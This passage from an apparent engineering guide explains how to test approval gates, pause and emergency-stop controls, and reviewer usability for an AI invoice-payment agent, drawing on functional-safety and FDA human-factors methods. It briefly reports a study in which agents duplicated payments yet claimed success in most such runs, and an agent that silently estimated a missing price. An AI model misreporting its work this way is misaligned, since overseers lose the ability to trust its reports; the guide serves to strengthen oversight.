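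In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues used a simulator to measure how steadily drivers kept to their lane after the automation switched off. Drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave distracted drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With the shorter warning, drivers decided faster but generally drove worse.

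These times aren't directly comparable, because the first study measured when drivers resumed control and the second measured when their driving became steady. They also come from simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody. Still, they show a gap that the minimum-risk manoeuvre doesn't cover. The manoeuvre protects a driver who fails to respond, but a driver who grabs the wheel after four seconds ends it and may not steer steadily for another half a minute. Regulation 157 addresses part of this gap by requiring the system to check whether the driver is looking at the road before it treats a hand on the wheel as a takeover, and to suspend films and other distractions on the car's screens.

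The handoff measures for the invoice agent also distinguish accepting a case from understanding it. The company could adapt the car's check by asking the new owner to state how much has already been paid before the gate lets them pay the rest.

### What does not carry over to office software

The four- and ten-second limits suit a car on a motorway but not invoice approval. A finance team that used them would reject valid invoices because a reviewer was on the phone.

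The bigger difference is that office software can usually hold an action until a person has reviewed it. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second while the driver decides what to do, so its designers have to make the takeover fast. A payment can stay in a queue for an hour with almost no harm. Where a hold is possible, adding one is usually better than training operators to react in 60 seconds instead of 90. But an agent that trades shares or manages a power supply may have as little time as the car.

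Stopping is also easier to verify in a car than in an invoice agent. Anyone can see that the car is standing still, but a bank may still carry out a payment the agent ordered yesterday, even if the agent's server is now off. Qin and colleagues note that a blocked action in software leaves no physical trace, whereas a robot may already have dropped something. Blocking a payment in advance is therefore cleaner than halting a robot arm, but a payment that has gone through can be as hard to reverse as a robot's action.

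Finally, a driver is in the car, but the agent's operator may be in a meeting, asleep or on another continent. The agent will keep paying invoices unless it has a built-in check that the operator is available. The company could let the agent pay without approval only while an operator is on duty and has confirmed this within the last hour. The tester then lets the confirmation expire during a batch and checks that the agent finishes the current payment order, starts no new one and notifies a second person.

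## Reliability tests: whether the controls work every time they are needed

The safety calculations assumed that the stop works when the operator presses it. Reliability tests measure how often it does. A failure on demand occurs when a control does not work at the moment someone needs it. The term comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes the standard's measure as the probability that a safety system cannot perform its function when required.

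Reviewers use the approval gate every day, so they complain within hours if it stops accepting decisions. But the company may need the emergency stop only once in three years. Suppose the stop uses its own credential at the bank, which expires in June. The button is still on the dashboard and the agent still pays invoices, so nobody has a reason to check the credential. In October an operator presses the button and nothing happens. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* says such a fault may stay unrevealed until the next demand or test, whichever comes first. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* describes the same problem with rollback, the return to an earlier version of an agent. If nobody has rehearsed it, missing permissions or mismatched versions may be discovered only when someone first attempts it during an incident.

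### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a control passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n when that rate is small. A control with failure rate p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing this kind of bound in 1983.

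| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean trials | Time in simulation, at one minute each | Time with quarterly drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 10 uses | 29 | Half an hour | 7 years |
| Fails less than once in 100 uses | 299 | 5 hours | 75 years |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 uses | 2,995 | 50 hours | 749 years |

To support a failure rate below 1%, the tester needs 299 trials if no failures are allowed and 473 if one is allowed. The company has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures before testing starts, because a tester who keeps adding trials after each failure will sometimes get a good result by luck. If a developer repairs the fault, the count starts again at zero for the repaired version.

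Clean trials, those without a failure, also do little to distinguish between two low failure rates. Kaur's formula for AI models that rarely produce harmful output applies equally to a stop command. A control that fails once in 1,000 uses is 77% as likely to get through 520 trials without a failure as one that fails once in 2,000. A company therefore can't use 520 clean trials to support a claim that it halved the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

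The trials also have to resemble real use. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults, which deliberately uses difficult cases, from testing to estimate reliability, which needs cases in the proportions that users will meet. The number of faults found is a poor measure of reliability. In Adams's study of nine large IBM programs, which Zhao cites, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

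Realistic use of the approval gate means ordinary invoices on ordinary days. But people press the emergency stop when something is already wrong, so most of its trials should take place with a hanging bank connection, an overloaded server or a faulty queue.

### When to repeat a test and when to vary it

Unchanged software behaves the same way every time it gets the same input in the same state, so pausing an idle agent with an empty queue hundreds more times adds almost nothing to the first test. The tester should vary the queue length, the step the agent is on, the bank's response time and the time of day, choosing combinations at random. Tests for timing-dependent faults do need repetition, with slightly varied timing, because two events a few milliseconds apart may arrive in a different order each time.

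Behaviour that depends on a language model can change although nothing else has. Suppose the agent fails to escalate a certain kind of duplicate in one run out of ten. Three runs will all look fine with a probability of 73%, and twenty runs with a probability of 12%. Experiments on whether models refuse harmful requests show the same effect:

- *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that three or fewer runs per request underestimate the failure rate. Failures occurred even at temperature zero, the setting that is meant to remove most of the randomness.
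- In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per request.
- *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single run would misclassify about 7.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small and by now old model.

None of these experiments involved escalation, so the invoice company should use their method but measure its own rates. It should also look at more than the final result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency in the outcome from consistency in the steps taken and in the cost. If an agent refers a duplicate to the finance team in all thirty runs but creates a payment order first in two of them, its outcome is consistent but its steps are not. Besides repeating a request unchanged, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests it in different words and during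 a technical fault.

However, repeated runs cannot replace different scenarios. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the uncertainty from variation between runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 programming tasks eight times each. It failed 83 every time, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on the other 35. One run would have given the same result as eight for the 93 tasks with consistent results.

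A correction for this exists. If a test has n runs in total and m runs per scenario, the effective number of independent trials is about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ measures how alike the results within one scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, uses this formula for test runs that share a template. Suppose the tester runs ten duplicate invoices thirty times each, and ρ is 0.5. The 300 runs are then worth about 19 independent trials. Even if the agent escalates every time, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 14%, compared with 1% for 300 different invoices. A test without failures can't reveal ρ, so the tester has to estimate it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

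A sensible plan is to run several hundred different invoices a few times each to estimate the overall rate, and to do 20 to 50 runs of each of the few scenarios where a miss would be most expensive.

### Breaking things on purpose

In a fault test, the tester causes a fault, checks what the controls do while it lasts, and checks them again after recovery. The table gives the required results for the invoice company.

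| Fault | While it lasts | After recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The gate restarts while a proposal waits | No payment goes out | The proposal is still waiting, with its original deadline |
| The network delivers an approval twice | The gate records one decision | The bank's ledger shows one order |
| The notification service is down | Proposals stay on hold and visible on the approval screen, and an alert reaches someone by another route | Reviewers get one notice for each open proposal and none for those already decided |
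| The identity provider, which checks logins, is down | The gate refuses new decisions, but the operator can still stop the agent | Reviewers can decide again, and the emergency login no longer works |
| The network splits, so the agent can reach the bank but not the operator | The agent starts no new payments after two minutes without contact | The agent's list of orders matches the bank's |
| The log is full | The gate releases no payment that it cannot record, but the stop still works | The log shows the gap and any stop command given during it |
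| The queue floods with 5,000 proposals | The gate loses none and releases none without a decision, and the stop takes effect within ten seconds | Every proposal reaches a final state |

The gate and the stop may need to respond to the same fault in opposite ways. The gate should hold a payment that nobody can record or authorise. The stop should work even if the log is full, because the company can reconstruct the record of a stop later but may not be able to recover money the agent has paid out. The operator therefore also needs a separate emergency login for when the identity provider is down. This login should only be able to stop the agent, since restarting it can wait until normal logins work again.

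The restart test should include a software update. Cloudflare describes approval gates that can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running. In that time, developers will probably replace the gate's software at least once, and the new version may not be able to read a proposal saved by the old one. The tester can save a proposal under the old version, install the update and then approve the proposal.

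Slow services are often harder to handle than ones that have failed completely. If the identity provider refuses a connection, the gate detects the failure immediately. If the provider takes 40 seconds to answer, the gate may run out of connections while it waits, and the stop command may get stuck behind the waiting requests. The tester should run each outage in the table once as a complete failure and once as a long delay. Srivastava also includes heavy load and a failure of the monitoring system.

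In the flood test, the tester increases the number of open proposals in steps and measures how long the stop takes at each step. If the stop takes three seconds with ten open proposals but four minutes with 5,000, it shares a queue with the proposals and needs a separate route. The usability tests cover whether reviewers could read that many proposals.

Finally, the tester needs evidence that the planted fault occurred. If a script was supposed to cut the connection during the payment order but cut it a second too late, the run tested only an ordinary payment. Li excludes runs in which the agent never attempted the write that the fault was meant to disrupt.

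### Exactly one payment after a crash

The hardest fault to handle is a crash around the time of payment. Suppose the gate sends an order to the bank, and the connection breaks before an answer arrives. The bank may never have received the order, may have carried it out, or may still be working on it. The supplier may be paid twice if the gate resends the order, or not at all if it doesn't.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique reference that the sender attaches to an order. If a second order arrives with the same key, the bank returns the result of the first and pays nothing more. The gate has to create the key when it saves the approval, before it sends anything, and use the same key after a restart. The tester then crashes the gate at four points:

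| The gate crashes | Required result after the restart |
|---|---|
| Before it saves the approval | The invoice is still waiting, and the reviewer can see that |
| After saving the approval, before sending the order | The gate sends the order |
| After sending the order, before the bank answers | The gate sends it again with the same key, and the ledger shows one order |
| After the bank answers, before the gate saves the result | The gate repeats the order with the same key, learns that the bank has paid, and records the payment |

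The second row can conflict with the rule against using an approval twice. If the gate crashes after marking the approval as used but before sending the order, it may reject the approval as already used when it restarts, and never pay. The gate should count a repeated order with the same key as part of the same use.

Even capable models do not reliably handle such cases by themselves. In September 2026, Li tested nine models on six simulated services with twelve kinds of fault, and compared every run with a ledger of what had actually happened. Li instructed the models to make each action happen exactly once. When only the acknowledgement of a completed action was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, checking showed nothing, so they sent it again and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs.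 When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs. In nine out of ten runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Waiting before the check helps if the company knows how long a request can be in transit. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait did so in only 84%. Li also proves that checking can't guarantee exactly one action unless the delay has a known limit.

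Idempotency keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. None of the 432 repeated requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second. The gate should therefore attach the key instead of leaving this to the agent. These results come from a simulation, but the mechanism is the same for real payments.

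Many software libraries repeat failed requests automatically. When Li added such retries, the share of runs with exactly one action fell from 72% to 50%, so the tester should find out whether the company's bank software repeats requests automatically. If the bank doesn't accept keys, orders with an unknown result should go to a person who can check with the bank.

### How often to drill

Many successful trials in March can show that the stop's software is sound, but not that its credential will still be valid in October. Detecting faults that arise later requires regular tests, and functional safety has a simple formula for how much the interval between tests matters.

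Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per year, and the company tests the control every τ years. For small values, the chance that a fault occurs between two tests is about λ × τ. On average it occurs halfway through the interval, so the control is then broken for τ/2. The average share of time for which the control is broken without anyone knowing is therefore

(λ × τ) × (τ/2) / τ = λ × τ / 2.

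With one fault every two years, λ is 0.5.

| Test interval | Average unavailability | Broken days per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 25% | 91 |
| Quarterly | 6% | 23 |
| Monthly | 2% | 8 |
| Weekly | 0.5% | 2 |

If emergencies occur at random times, the unavailability is also the probability of a failure on demand from this cause. For yearly tests, λ × τ is too large for the shortcut to be accurate, and the exact figure is about 21%. These figures are averages over the time between tests. With quarterly drills, the chance that the stop is broken rises from almost zero just after a successful drill to nearly 12% the day before the next one.

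AWS includes quarterly exercises in its highest maturity level, though for rollback rather than an emergency stop. Srivastava suggests retesting controls monthly in the highest monitoring tier and quarterly in the next, as illustrative defaults. A monthly run using the stop drill's test payments takes the invoice company's staff perhaps an hour or two, which seems worthwhile to cut the unavailability from 6% to 2%.

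The formula belongs to the methods around IEC 61508. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), slides from the 61508 Association, show the fuller versions in part 6 of the standard, which include repair time. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the simple version under several assumptions:

- **Faults occur at a constant rate.** Credentials that expire on a fixed date don't, so the company should put those dates in a calendar as well.
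- **The test finds every hidden fault.** Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this overly optimistic for many applications, because a complete test may be infeasible or dangerous.
- **Repair takes almost no time and leaves the control as good as new.** If the agent keeps running during a two-week repair, that adds about another 2%. If the company pauses the agent until the stop works again, it adds nothing.

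The second assumption has the largest effect. If a monthly drill finds only 80% of the faults because it doesn't test the helper program, and a complete drill once a year finds the rest, each group of faults adds to the average probability that the control will fail when needed. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a vendor's paper, calculates the two contributions separately and adds them. The faults that the monthly drill finds contribute 1.7% and the others contribute 5%. The total of 6.7% is slightly worse than four complete drills a year would give.

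The fault rate is usually a guess. A control that averages one fault every two years has a 37% chance of showing none in two years of drills, so a clean record barely tests the estimate. The formula also comes from hardware. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* notes that the average measure is primarily oriented towards hardware, and models on-demand software as repeated trials with a constant failure probability. For the invoice agent, the formula fits expired credentials, withdrawn permissions and changed addresses, but not design faults in the gate's software, which have been there since installation. Repeating the same drill every month won't find those faults.

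### Failures that two controls share

Companies often justify a weak control by pointing to a second one. If the pause command fails 10% of the time and the bank's withdrawal of access fails 20% of the time, both will fail together 2% of the time only if the failures are independent. Without evidence of independence, Srivastava allows for a joint failure rate anywhere from 0% to 10%, since the two can't fail together more often than the pause command fails.

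The pause command and the bank withdrawal might share a login service, a network or an administrator's phone. An AI model that checks the agent's payments may make the same mistakes as the agent if both are the same model with different prompts. According to Hsu and colleagues, on platforms where a company builds many agents, one credential template with excessive rights puts the same fault into every agent at once.

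Functional safety engineers account for this with the beta factor, the share of faults that hit all the parallel parts together. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a system has three identical components and needs two of them to work. Only 10% of faults are shared, yet they account for about 87% of the system's unavailability, because two separate faults rarely coincide. Suppose two stop controls each develop one fault every two years and are tested quarterly. By the same calculation, the chance that both are unavailable at once is 0.5% if no faults are shared and about 1% if a tenth are. A third control would help little unless it avoided the shared causes.

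The tester can look for these causes by listing everything each control needs, including people, and marking the items that appear on both lists. They then make each marked item unavailable in staging and try both controls. Srivastava would treat two controls as possibly correlated until a test in which both are degraded shows otherwise.

### What to retest after a change

Every test result applies to one configuration. Repeating all tests after every change would be safe, but so expensive that the company would soon stop doing it. Srivastava proposes recording which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on, and how critically. If the evidence depends critically on a part, a major change to that part invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a retest, and a small patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. Where the dependence is looser, each response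 is one step milder. For the invented refund agent, a major model update invalidates one of four pieces of evidence, requires a retest of another and a review of a third, and does not affect the fourth.

For the invoice company, this could lead to the following rules:

| Change | Repeat | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All escalation scenarios with repeated runs, the calibration check, the agent's response to rejections, and one stop drill | The €5,000 boundary tests, which don't involve the model |
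| New tool, such as a company card | Every forbidden step on the new payment route, the crash tests for it, and a stop drill with the tool in use | Crash tests for the old routes |
| Changed permissions | Every gate command with the agent's credential, and the credential checks in the stop drill | Escalation scenarios, if the agent's tools are the same |
| New approval screen | The display checks and the usability tests, including seeded errors | Crash tests, if the gate's software is unchanged |
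| New reviewers or operators | A timed stop by each new operator, seeded errors for new reviewers, the escalation contacts, and the removal of leavers' access | Tests without people |
| New gate or bank software | The functional, security and fault tests, with the count of clean trials back at zero | Escalation scenarios, if the agent receives the same information |

Hsu and colleagues list changes that would normally void their whole reliability claim: a new area of use, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control, new paths for agents to delegate work to each other, and a change to the model or harness that can alter tested behaviour. So if the invoice agent starts paying salaries, the company should plan a new test campaign and set its floors again.

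A provider may update a model, or a bank may alter its service, without notice. Running a fixed set of perhaps fifty scenarios every week can reveal a large shift in the agent's behaviour, although it will miss small ones. Twenty patches that each seemed harmless may also add up to a different system. Srivastava's rules don't cover this, so the company needs its own limit, such as a full retest after ten patches or six months.

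## Usability tests: whether people can understand and operate the controls

Usability tests check whether reviewers and operators can find the right control, understand what it will do and use it correctly, including on a phone during an incident. Most reliability tests don't check this, because a script gives the commands. Checking whether reviewers still catch wrong proposals at the end of a long working day requires separate tests.

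Medical device manufacturers have developed these methods furthest, because a nurse who misreads a pump's display can seriously harm a patient. The international standard is IEC 62366-1. In the US, manufacturers also use guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The FDA revised it on 3 August 2026, mainly to align its terms with IEC 62366-1 and other current standards. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the core expectations haven't changed, so the 2016 advice on test design is still a good model.

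### What to measure

The tester gives each participant a realistic task and records five things:

- **Completion without help:** the participant gets the right result using only what they would have at work. If they ask "is this the right button?" and the tester nods, they have had help.
- **Time:** how long the participant takes from learning of the problem to giving the right command.
- **Wrong actions:** everything the participant does that doesn't serve the task, sorted by consequence. Opening the wrong menu costs a few seconds, but approving the wrong invoice may cost €9,000.
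- **Comprehension of consequences:** whether the participant can say what the control will and won't do. For example, an operator who pauses the agent should know whether the payment scheduled at the bank for tomorrow will still go out.
- **Recovery from a slip:** whether the participant notices a mistake and corrects it before it does harm.

The FDA treats time as a measure of success only where speed matters to the patient, as with a defibrillator. For the invoice agent, speed matters when someone pauses it, stops it or takes over a case. Timing approvals would only encourage participants to skip checking the account number. Participants who give up have no completion time, so the tester should report those failures separately from the average time.

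The FDA recommends testing comprehension with open, neutrally worded questions. "What will happen to the orders in the queue?" is better than "The queue will stop now, won't it?" To test recovery, the tester can start the task just after a slip, for example by telling the participant that they have approved the €9,000 invoice instead of the €7,200 one. The FDA also wants observers to record close calls, in which a participant makes a mistake but corrects it in time, since the next user may not notice the same mistake.

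### Why satisfaction ratings are not enough

Asking people whether they like the controls takes much less work than testing whether they can use them. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports that its interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and describes this as a positive result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked twelve people to complete three tasks with the same interface. Of the 31 attempts that ran to the end, 16 produced a wrong result. In one task, the agent had to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. In six attempts it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

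People can be satisfied because they haven't noticed their mistakes. The FDA describes participants who make several errors and then have no complaints in the interview. It therefore uses interviews to explain observations, not replace them. Interviews can also reveal problems that observers miss. For example, a participant who made no mistakes may say they nearly pressed the wrong button twice.

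### Early tests and the final test

Early tests are meant to find design problems while they are still easy to fix. The final test checks whether real users can perform every critical task with the finished design. IEC 62366-1 calls these formative and summative evaluation, and the FDA calls the final test human factors validation testing.

| | Early tests | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A sketch or prototype | The version people will use at work |
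| Participants | Anyone useful, including the developers' colleagues | People who represent the real users |
| Conversation | Participants may think aloud, and the tester may ask questions | Participants work as they would alone and answer questions afterwards |
| Training | As needed | The same training as real users get, followed by a break |
| Result | A list of things to change | Evidence for or against release |

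If a company skips the early tests and finds design flaws in the final one, the FDA counts the final test as an early test. The company then has to fix the flaws and test again.

The FDA defines a critical task as one that could cause serious harm if someone does it wrong or doesn't do it. The invoice company could count any task as critical if a mistake might send money to the wrong place or leave the agent running when it should stop, but finding last month's report wouldn't qualify.

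The FDA suggests waiting an hour, or one or more days, between training and testing because people forget. Operators rarely need the emergency stop, so the company should test some of them several months after training.

The FDA applies a stricter standard to critical errors than a pass mark. It considers what caused the error, how much harm it could do and whether a better design would prevent it, rather than the share of participants who made it. In its hypothetical example, a device pumps fluid into a patient, and three participants start to flush the line before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they explain that the on-screen options confused them, and two participants who made no mistake say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the error.

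The preferred remedy is a design that makes the error impossible, and the second choice is a protective measure such as a warning. Instructions and training come last because people forget them. A manufacturer that responds to a critical error by promising more training must show that the training works with new test data. If three operators confuse "pause" with "stop", the invoice company should change the buttons before it rewrites the manual.

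Some errors come from the test itself. A participant may not check an account number because they assume an invoice in a test must be harmless. The FDA accepts such explanations, but a large number of them suggests that the test wasn't realistic enough and needs repeating.

Small changes don't always justify a new final test. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) describes the three levels of reporting in a companion guidance from May 2026. Some modified devices need only a conclusion and a short summary. If there are no new or affected critical tasks, the manufacturer explains why. The highest level requires a full report with validation testing. The invoice company could likewise write one line about a new logo but run a new test when it moves the stop button.

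### Test tasks for the seven controls

A task that reads "press the pause button" tests only whether the participant can find the button labeled "pause". The script should describe a situation and let the participant choose the control. The company itself set the time limits below.

| Control | What the participant learns | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A €7,200 invoice is waiting. The supplier's bank account has changed, and a letter on the desk confirms the new one. | Before approving, the participant writes down the payee, the amount, the new account and the reason for the review, all correctly. They approve only this invoice. |
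| Rejection | The goods on a €12,000 invoice never arrived. The company must not pay. | The participant rejects the right invoice and can say that the supplier may still send a corrected one. |
| Modification | The supplier has agreed to take €4,800 instead of €8,400. | The order is for €4,800, no other field has changed, and the participant knows that nothing more is due. |
| Escalation | The agent has sent a case about a €300 invoice. | The participant can say which decision the agent needs and by when, and compares both invoices before answering. |
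| Pause | The bank is unavailable until 2 p.m. The agent should wait and then carry on. | The participant pauses the agent within 30 seconds, without help, and later resumes it with the same queue. |
| Handoff | A supplier disputes a €4,000 invoice, and the participant takes over from the agent. | Within five minutes, the participant can say that the company has paid €1,500, another €1,000 is on its way, and €1,500 is still open. |
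| Emergency stop | The participant is on a train. A colleague calls to say that every order in the queue has a wrong account number. | Starting with a locked phone, the participant chooses the stop, not the pause, within 60 seconds. They can say how staff can still make urgent payments. |

The last task should start with a locked phone because logging in may take longer than finding the button. If the tester opens the dashboard first, the test won't detect a forgotten password. The command should stop the agent in the staging environment, where the tester should check that it arrived.

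A participant who pauses the agent when the queue itself is wrong has made a critical error, even if they did it in five seconds, because someone may later resume the queue.

### How many participants

If a problem affects a share p of all users, the chance that at least one of n participants encounters it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a problem affects one user in ten, a test with five participants has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of the problem appearing at least once. With 15 participants, the chance is 79%.

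| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 83% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 1 in 20 | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 14% | 26% |

The FDA generally recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. It bases this on a 2003 study by Faulkner, who tested software with 60 people and then calculated what share of the known problems smaller samples of them would have found. Samples of five users found 86% on average, but the worst sample found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and always at least 90%. These averages are higher than the 79% in the table, probably because many of the problems affected more than one user in ten.

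Seeing a problem once is weak evidence of how often it will occur. If all 15 participants choose the right button, the upper bound on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is 18%. If one of the 15 gets it wrong, the bound is about 28%. Supporting a rate below 1% would take 299 participants with no errors, which is more people than most finance departments employ. The sample-size formula also assumes that the observer notices the problem when it appears.

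Reviewers and operators do different tasks, so each group needs its own 15 participants, or 30 in total. A company with three reviewers and two operators can't find that many among its own staff. It can test all five to learn whether those people can use the controls, and give new employees the same tasks when they join. To find design problems, it can invite accounts staff from other companies. A vendor that sells approval software to hundreds of companies can find enough participants and should test the full 15 per group.

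The FDA normally excludes the manufacturer's own employees from the final test, unless all users are necessarily employees. The invoice company falls under that exception, but whoever built the approval screen should still not take part.

### Labels, language and interruptions

**Labels.** In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user wants to pause an alarm but switches it off permanently, although the symbol is labelled "silence". The suggested remedies are to stop using that word and to ask for confirmation before an alarm is permanently switched off. A dashboard with buttons for "Pause", "Stop" and "Cancel" can cause the same confusion. The tester can show people the three words on paper and ask what each would do to the queue, to tomorrow's order and to the finance team's own payments. If their answers differ, the buttons need longer labels, such as "Pause and keep the queue"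 and "Stop everything".

The extra confirmation should go on the actions where a mistake would do the most damage. For the invoice agent, that usually means approving a payment or resuming the agent, not stopping it. A question such as "Cancel this payment?" should never have a button labelled "Cancel", because it could mean yes or no.

**Button positions.** On some screens, the list moves up after each decision, so the next invoice's "approve" button appears under the reviewer's finger. A second tap then approves an invoice the reviewer hasn't read. The gate's protection against double clicks doesn't prevent this, because each tap is a valid approval of a different invoice. The tester should have participants decide on several invoices in a row, using the smallest phone that reviewers use.

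**Language.** Germans write 4,800 as 4.800, so a German reviewer who types "4.800" into an English-language form may approve a payment of €4.80. The FDA gives a similar example in which users enter a patient's weight in pounds when the device uses kilograms. For devices on the US market, it generally wants test participants who live in the US, because units, language and clinical practice differ between countries. A company that offers its controls in several languages should likewise run its test tasks in each one. Translation can also blur the distinction between pausing and stopping, because the German word "anhalten" can mean either.

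The FDA recommends that usability tests include people with physical or sensory limitations if the intended users may have them. Useful tasks include rejecting an invoice with the keyboard alone, telling a held payment from an approved one without relying on colour, and comparing two account numbers with a screen reader. Someone who can't compare the account numbers can't safely approve a change of bank details on that screen, so the company needs a different display for them.

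**Interruption and stress.** In the FDA's examples, an interrupted user leaves some fields blank without realizing it, and another assumes the device has kept the new settings when it has gone back to the old ones. To check for this, the tester calls the participant just after they have typed €4,800 and keeps them talking until the session expires. When the participant returns, the screen should make clear that the change hasn't taken effect. For the emergency stop, the tester can add two unrelated alerts and a colleague who keeps asking questions. The tester can also trigger a few false alarms earlier in the session, since people who have seen several may ignore a real one.

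### Studies of people supervising agents

This research often finds that people lack context. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, someone who approves only a high-level plan can't catch an error in one of its details. Showing everything doesn't solve this, because people may not read it all. In interviews with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that several skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because it was too long. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses users' accounts of failures, suggests giving people evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays.

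Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarizing an agent's work. Twelve employees of a large technology firm looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognized | Correct answers recognized | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
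| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides those steps. The checklist did best, but each summary was paired with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. For the approval screen, a checklist might show that the supplier is known and the account has changed, and list an assumption such as "the €1,200 surcharge is for fuel".

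Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface based on the checklist and tested it with twelve people. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. A company that measured only speed and satisfaction would probably have adopted the new interface without noticing this misplaced confidence. The screen therefore needs testing with wrong invoices as well as correct ones.

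In their first study, four of the twelve participants also wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting the agent's proposals. The invoice company's modification control gives reviewers such an option if they can find it.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 kinds of deceptive website design, such as preselected options. The researchers tested six agents, then compared the best one with people working alone and with people who supervised it and could take over. Supervision helped avoid these designs, but it narrowed people's attention and increased their mental load. An operator who follows the agent's every click may therefore miss an alert at the edge of the screen. Testers can check for this by placing one there during a task and seeing who notices it.

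These studies are small, and most of the participants know a lot about software. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks that were easy to review afterwards. The results are useful for deciding what to test, but they don't show how someone without that background, such as an accounts clerk, would perform. Interface design can also support only some aspects of oversight work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed a real oversight task for three months and distinguished these aspects from those it can't support.

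### The US defence department's approach

The US defence department tests people and systems together before it tries a system in the field. The department's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), an instruction on testing, requires plans to have actual operators carry out complete scenarios in a controlled environment. In May 2024, the department's AI office published frameworks for testing AI, which cover the model, the integrated system, its operational use, and human systems integration, or how well people and the system work together (CDAO, 2024). The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, adds calibrated trust, which means people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies.

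The invoice company could also use the complete scenario, with each participant working through one simulated morning instead of seven separate tasks. The participant approves two invoices, receives an alert about a third, pauses the agent, takes over the disputed case and then resumes the agent. This can reveal mistakes that happen between tasks, such as becoming absorbed in the dispute and forgetting that the agent is still paused.

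The same instruction calls for automated testing "to the maximum extent possible" for user acceptance. Automated tests can check that the stop button appears on every phone and sends the right command. But a script is programmed to press a specific button, so it can't show whether an operator would confuse the stop button with the pause button.

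## Usability tests: whether reviewers catch wrong proposals

A reviewer who finds every button at the first attempt and can say what each one does may still approve a wrong proposal. For example, an agent might propose paying €7,200 to a haulage firm, using an account number that differs from the supplier record by two digits. The screen would mark the change, but a reviewer who had approved sixty correct proposals since lunch might approve this one too. The interface tests would not have predicted this mistake, because their participants knew that someone was watching each decision.

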